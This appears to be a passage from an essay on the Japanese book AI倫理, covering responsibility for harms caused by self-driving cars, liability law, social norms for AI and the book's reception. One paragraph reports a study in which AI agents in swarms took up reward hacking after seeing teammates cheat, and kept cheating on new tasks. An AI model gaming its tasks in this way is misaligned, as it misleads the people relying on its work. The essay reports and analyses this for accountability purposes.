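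The comparison also has a moral version, which Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, sets out before rejecting it. If a chemicals company poisons a river to save money, most of us blame the company as well as its managers. Courtenage gives three conditions for this sort of blame:

1. **Control:** the company can consider its options, choose between them and carry out its choice.
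2. **Intention:** it has aims and a picture of the world, embodied in things like plans and policies.
3. **Knowledge:** it can recognise that poisoning the river is a harm and weigh this against the savings.

Intelligent machines seem able to do similar things. Courtenage objects that designers fix the beliefs and desires on which a machine bases its choices. He compares the machine to a person we would excuse because somebody had secretly manipulated them. People design companies too, but the members of a company bring their own free choices to its decisions.

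Courtenage's argument supports the book's conclusion without appealing to biology. But it allows an exception that Nishigaki and Kawashima can't accept, which is that a machine might have enough freedom to be responsible if its designers specified it only in very general terms. It is unclear whether today's learning systems come close to this. Developers don't write out every goal, but they do choose what to reward in training.

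The legal comparison has a further drawback for victims. Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested if their company can't pay its debts. If every self-driving car were an electronic person, the carmaker might put a small sum into each one and keep the rest of its money out of victims' reach. Ms Endo could be worse off than if the law did not recognise electronic persons.

### Would anyone still take care?

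Collective responsibility has a similar weakness. If a common fund will pay Ms Endo, the carmaker has less reason to spend money on testing in the rain.

Kawashima says the fund doesn't replace ordinary blame. People and organisations with clear failings should still answer for them, because this deters deliberate crimes and negligence and gives developers a reason to improve the technology. He adds that holding wrongdoers responsible has been the custom since the start of the modern era and would be difficult to change.

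This is a good reply, but it depends on finding the wrongdoers. The carmaker knows much more about its tests than Ms Endo does, so even if it had been careless, it might be able to present the crash as unforeseeable and leave the fund to pay. Kawashima's scheme therefore needs independent investigators with access to the car's records. It would also help to charge companies more if their cars cause more accidents, as Japan's medicines fund does with drug companies, because then even a company that escapes blame has a reason to prevent the next crash.

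Blame is also a poor way to make some people more careful. In an experiment, Inatani's team found that the better an autonomous machine performs, the harder people find it to manage its failures, because we are bad at noticing rare events. If Mr Hayashi's car has driven perfectly for three years, the threat of prison probably won't keep him alert enough to grab the wheel in time. The companies can do much more to prevent the crash than he can.

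Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three philosophical meanings of responsibility: being liable for what one has done, having a duty to look after something, and having to justify one's conduct. She observes that the debate about AI concentrates on liability and, to some extent, justification. Kawashima's layers are also mainly about liability, since they concern who answers for harm after it has happened.

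The duty to look after something applies earlier, and *Transformation of the Concept of Responsibility in Human-Artifacts Networks* (Naoe, 2025) suggests how a network might share it. Naoe thinks the traditional idea of an autonomous individual who can predict and control the results of an action no longer fits networks of people and technology. He proposes dividing responsibility unevenly, according to each participant's role. In Ms Endo's case, the supplier might have a duty to announce that its update was slower, the carmaker to check how the braking program handled the delay, and Mr Hayashi to keep the car maintained. The supplier then couldn't excuse itself by saying its software had worked perfectly.

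Naoe goes further than Kawashima, who still holds individuals responsible and adds collective responsibility for cases where no individual can be blamed. But the two ideas work well together, because clear roles would leave fewer accidents with no one to blame, and a fund could compensate the victims of those that remain.

### The law, and networks of AI agents

Ms Endo would probably get compensation under current Japanese law without the car having to be a person. Whoever operates a car for their own benefit, usually the owner, must compensate anyone it injures. To avoid liability, the owner has to prove that they took due care, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the car had no defect. Mr Hayashi couldn't prove all of this, so his compulsory insurance would pay. In 2018, a transport ministry panel favoured keeping this rule while ordinary and self-driving cars share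 the roads, and wanted insurers to be able to recover money from carmakers at fault.

Japanese product liability law is less helpful against the supplier. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they weren't negligent, but it covers only physical goods, so a car with faulty software counts as a defective product but the software alone doesn't.

The European Union has closed this loophole with a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply it to products sold after 9 December 2026. A court can also presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes this too difficult for the victim to prove. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI when somebody was at fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. None of these rules makes the AI system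 itself liable.

Cars are an unusually easy case because the law already requires owners to insure them. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) worry more about AI agents that delete databases, advise patients and write legal documents, often with irreversible effects. An agent's owner doesn't have to carry insurance, and agents from several companies may have contributed to the harm.

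Kawashima's example of this kind of network, in *The Ethics of Future Technology*, is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones average fell by more than 9% within minutes. Each trading program sold to protect its owner's money, which led other programs to sell as well. He argues that the programs were ordinary allopoietic machines, but together they took on a kind of autonomy, and people couldn't respond in time.

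Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) tests this concern in 17 preregistered experiments on six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate cheat and get away with it. Rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection, and agents that had started cheating continued to do so on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

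Kawashima is concerned with cases like this, since a developer who tested each agent alone would have found nothing wrong. But the harm wouldn't automatically belong in his collective layer. A company that sets hundreds of agents to work together ought to check how they behave as a group, so it is at fault if it doesn't monitor them. It would be harder to assign responsibility if the company did monitor its agents and rejected the first shortcut it found, but the practice spread anyway.

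## Where should rules for AI come from, and how did readers in Japan respond?

A company can check its AI agents for cheating only if somebody has decided what counts as cheating. Nishigaki and Kawashima want such rules to come from the moral views of the people who live with the technology.

In the book, a *social norm* is a rule that a society holds in common, and a *moral view* is one that a person forms from their own life. Sakurai explains that the book treats a society as an autopoietic system, closed in the same way as an individual mind, in which norms, actions and moral views affect one another. On this theory, nobody can install a norm in a society from outside, just as nobody can put a belief directly into a person's mind. A government can pass a law, but it becomes a norm only if people adopt it in what they say and do.

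Nishigaki and Kawashima write that norms start with empathy, because people can imagine how others feel and what others stand to gain or lose (p. 122, quoted by Sakurai). They expect this to lead towards norms that protect other people's happiness and dignity. They add that each person interprets the world in their own way and lives a life that nobody else could live for them (p. 148). Moral views come from that experience, so the book says we should respect every person as irreplaceable. A society should then combine these views into norms through *collective intelligence*, the idea that a group can arrive at something wiser than its members would alone.

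### A rule about job applications

Suppose a large employer buys software to rank job applicants. The software, trained on the records of past employees, gives low scores to anyone with a gap of more than a year in their CV. Ms Ueda, who spent two years nursing her father, is rejected within a minute of applying.

Until then, she had no particular opinion about recruitment software, but now she thinks it is wrong to penalise people for looking after their parents. This is a moral view in the book's sense, because she formed it from her own experience. She tells her story to a newspaper. Readers who have never nursed anyone imagine being in her position, while others object that the employer needs some way to get through 20,000 applications. After a long argument among unions, employers and politicians, most people come to accept that software shouldn't mark applicants down for time spent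 caring for a relative.

Nishigaki and Kawashima write that designers should make AI follow social norms (p. 124), so the developers remove CV gaps from the calculation. People then see how the new version works, and their moral views may change again. Suppose the software keeps learning and finds that employees with out-of-date training certificates tend to leave early. Ms Ueda couldn't attend courses while she was nursing her father, so her score drops again, although nobody has broken the rule as written. Nishigaki and Kawashima recognised that systems that learn are hard to check. Here, somebody would have to compare carers' scores with other applicants' scores, and society might need a stricter norm about results.

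As Sakurai describes the proposal, people would use AI to help create and update norms, guided by their own empathy, though only people can make or change them. For example, a ministry might use AI to summarise 50,000 public comments on recruitment software. But a summary of the most common complaints could easily leave out a rare but serious one, so officials would still have to read many of the comments.

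Kawashima explains in *The Ethics of Future Technology* why this work never ends. He says ethics means continuing to ask how people should form an order they can live in, not just listing prohibitions. New technology keeps raising questions that existing customs don't answer. For example, nobody had to decide whether one person's organ could become another's until drugs could suppress the immune system. He thinks we have to say yes and no to technology at the same time, because society and technology shape each other.

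### When empathy runs out

Ms Ueda's case is easy, because most people can imagine having a parent who needs care. Suppose Mr Ono also has a two-year gap in his CV, but he spent it in prison for theft. He came out fifteen years ago and has worked honestly since. Far fewer people will imagine themselves in his position, and many may be glad that the software keeps him out of their office. Some of them have been burgled, so their moral views come from experience too. They could combine those views into a norm that shuts him out of most jobs for life.

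Kawashima's warning about discrimination shows that he was aware of this sort of danger. He also says in his grant report that the ethics of individuals is the foundation for the ethics of society. People still produce their own thoughts, which AI can't directly control, and he thinks forgetting this would reduce them to the level of machines. So someone can always object to a bad norm, although being free to object doesn't get Mr Ono a job.

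The book's best reply, on page 148, is that Mr Ono's life is as irreplaceable as anyone else's, so adopting a norm that ignores him fails to respect him as a person. This is a good reason to reject the norm, but it creates a problem for the theory. If respect for each person limits what a majority may decide, at least one important rule doesn't depend on what most people feel. If such respect is just another norm, the majority can drop it. Nishigaki and Kawashima would do better to accept the limit, even though it means rules for AI don't come entirely from below.

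Combining more people's views doesn't necessarily help Mr Ono either. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton described a competition to guess the weight of an ox, which became a famous example of collective intelligence. Nearly 800 people entered, and the middle guess was within 1% of the true weight because the guesses that were too high balanced those that were too low. Prejudices don't balance out if most people share the same one, and nobody can check the crowd's answer afterwards by measuring the right one. Asking a lot of people is still worthwhile, mainly because they know about different harms. The developers might never have noticed the problem with training certificates if nobody like Ms Ueda had complained.

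Kawashima cites another principle that could help, Heinz von Foerster's idea that acting ethically means acting to increase the number of choices. An employer loses very little by having to read Mr Ono's application, while Mr Ono could lose nearly every chance of a job. But choices can also be a burden. Kawashima's example is prenatal testing, where parents must decide whether to have the test and what to do if it suggests that the child has a serious condition, which he calls an extremely hard choice. The principle therefore can't replace a judgement about which choices matter and to whom.

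### The government's seven principles

The Japanese government's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, from March 2019, contains seven principles. They cover human rights and dignity; education; privacy; security; fair competition; fairness, accountability and transparency; and innovation. Sakurai quotes a passage that calls for better ways to check AI's quality and reliability, and for research on its ethical and economic aspects.

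Sakurai brings up this document himself. None of the passages he quotes from the book discusses it or any other published guideline. He says that AI ethics, in the book's sense, is a matter of people making social norms through empathy rather than of setting rules that AI must obey. Kawashima's grant report also lists a separate article he wrote in 2019 about the place of "human-centredness" in an AI society.

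Officials and invited experts drew up the seven principles, so the principles on their own don't meet the book's requirement that norms grow from people's moral views. The government asked the public to comment on a draft, but few people reply to such requests, and those who do are commenting on a text someone else wrote.

A rule can be good wherever it came from, so its origin may not matter. Japan passed its Equal Employment Opportunity Act in 1985 partly so that it could ratify a United Nations convention on discrimination against women. Many employers opposed the law, but attitudes to women's careers changed considerably in the following decades. The book's theory allows for this, because norms also influence moral views. A principle from above can start the process, and it gives somebody like Mr Ono something to appeal to before the public sympathises with him.

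The list is too general to settle some disagreements. Almost everyone agrees that recruitment software should be fair, but the employer may think it is fair to apply the same rule about gaps to every applicant, while Ms Ueda thinks this is unfair because carers are much more likely to have gaps. The book's process would add the experience of people like her.

That process takes time, though, and the philosopher Yasuo Deguchi doubts that societies have had enough time. In slides for a lecture on how humans and AI ought to relate, he calls AI an "Oops-it's-here technology". He says it improves faster than its developers expect, and people have to accept it after companies have put it to use. They then improvise a response before anybody has worked out how it affects their values and laws. If he is right, Ms Ueda's society would still be debating the first version of the software when the employer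 installed the third. This is a good argument for having some general rules in advance, even if people have to correct them later.

Japan's rules in 2026 are still mostly voluntary. An act passed in May 2025 promotes AI development and use. It lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but it contains no fines. Two ministries published more detailed guidelines for business in 2024, building on the 2019 principles.

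Kurihara (2026), in *AI Ethics*, argues that Japan is promoting AI but has hardly discussed what restraints it needs in education. He was introducing a new book by twelve researchers that has the same main title as Nishigaki and Kawashima's. Kurihara worries that people who depend too much on AI, especially the young, will become worse at thinking for themselves. If he is right, this is a serious problem for Nishigaki and Kawashima's proposal, because a society can't learn much from combining a million people's moral views if most of those people got their views from the same few chatbots.

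### Surveillance and creative work

Kawashima's grant report doesn't give the book's conclusions about a society that watches and sorts people, but a scandal in Japan shows how the book's theory of norms might apply to such a society. In August 2019, a month before the book came out, the public learned that the company behind Rikunabi, a popular job-hunting site for students, had been selling employers scores that estimated how likely each student was to turn down a job offer. The company calculated the scores partly from students' browsing history, and nearly 8,000 of the students hadn't given valid consent.

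People were angry, the company ended the service, and the privacy regulator told it to change its practices. Parliament tightened the privacy law the following year. This is quite close to the process in the book, since many people could imagine being one of those students. But the reaction started only because the scores became public. People can't form a moral view from experience if they don't know they are being sorted, so the book's proposal depends on rules that make companies disclose what they are doing.

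The publisher's summary includes a question about judging what AI creates but no answer, and general principles don't settle it either. In January 2024, after winning the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's leading literary awards, the novelist Rie Kudan said that about 5% of her book was text from ChatGPT. She later explained that she had used it for the replies of an AI in the story. Some readers thought this was cheating, while others saw it as no different from quoting any other source. They had no settled norm to apply, and Nishigaki and Kawashima expect one to form through arguments like theirs.

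### How readers in Japan responded

There is little record of how readers received *AI倫理*, and press reviews are hard to find. Kawashima reports that various media interviewed him, partly because he had written books for general readers. By contrast, Nishigaki's previous book, *AI原論*, received a fourteen-page review by Katsuya Yamamoto in a philosophy journal from Yamaguchi University.

Two academic articles, one by Sato and one by Sakurai, engage closely with *AI倫理*. Sato thinks the book puts free will and responsibility in the wrong order. Sakurai accepts most of its framework and works out what it requires of people. He is less worried about AI taking over than about people misusing it or getting used to doing whatever it suggests. Somebody who always accepts an online shop's recommendations may end up with books they don't want to read. This does little harm, but Sakurai thinks a government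 that followed AI in the same way could make serious policy mistakes.

He therefore gives managers and public officials different duties from ordinary users. Managers and officials must understand the dangers of AI before they use it and be able to explain that use if asked. He also wants them to be trained in ethics. Ordinary users must watch whether the people in charge of a system are training it on suitable data, because a biased selection can produce unfair results even if the system was meant to make decisions fairer.

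The duties of managers and officials are reasonable, but users could hardly carry out theirs. Ms Ueda has no access to the data behind the recruitment software, and wouldn't have time to study it if she did. Unions, journalists and regulators are better placed to study it for her, as long as the law gives them access.

Sakurai also leaves open some possibilities that the book rules out. He is more hopeful than Nishigaki about machines and language, and he points out that nobody has proved that AI with free will is impossible. He postpones discussing the ethics of such systems and of general-purpose AI. In 2020 he expected society to rely on specialised tools for some time, because people would still have to choose the right tool for each problem. By 2026, general-purpose models routinely choose tools themselves, so part of the discussion he postponed is now due. His distinction between general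 ability and free will is still useful, because a system can gain the first without the second.

Nishigaki's underlying theory has had a wider influence than this book. The roboticist Tadahiro Taniguchi says he found *基礎情報学* (Fundamental Informatics) in a university bookshop as a doctoral student and felt a strong sympathy with it. He later presented his research at Nishigaki's seminar, and Nishigaki encouraged him to write his first book. Taniguchi uses robots with bodies to study how symbols get their meaning. He thinks symbols have to emerge through interaction, and that it is a mistake to try to attach them to the world one by one.

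In 2023, Taniguchi, Kawashima and the game researcher Akihito Inoue edited a collection that brought the two theories together. Taniguchi writes in the afterword that the contributors disagree about whether robots could share meaning with us as members of society. This matters because *AI倫理* relies on a firm line between living things and machines, and people who know the theory well and largely admire it don't all draw that line in the same place.

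### The authors' later books

Kawashima has kept to the book's main position. His *生成AI社会* (Generative AI Society) came out in October 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT's release, and the publisher's outline includes a chapter on the essential differences between humans and machines. In the subtitle, he calls for a move from "disorderly" to "ethical" creativity.

The list of problems has changed and no longer starts with self-driving cars. The outline of the 2024 book mentions chatbots that repeat discriminatory remarks, hiring systems that favour men, companies that train AI on creators' work without permission, political disinformation, and heavy use of electricity and water. The editor adds that people may be taking part in large-scale exploitation without knowing it. Empathy is harder here than in Ms Ueda's case, because somebody who asks a chatbot for a recipe doesn't see the power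 station or the illustrator whose pictures went into the training data, and is unlikely to think about either.

Nishigaki returned to the subject in May 2026 with *AI人類学* (AI Anthropology), whose subtitle refers to a "super-ethics" for the age of generative AI. According to the National Diet Library's record, he considers whether the explosive spread of systems like ChatGPT will make humanity happy. He raises doubts about generative AI in the first part, where the opening chapter covers deep learning, large language models and what he still calls the singularity "hypothesis", and the second chapter covers why Japan fell behind in digital technology. These headings suggest that he remains sceptical, but they don't show whether better language models have changed his mind about meaning or responsibility.
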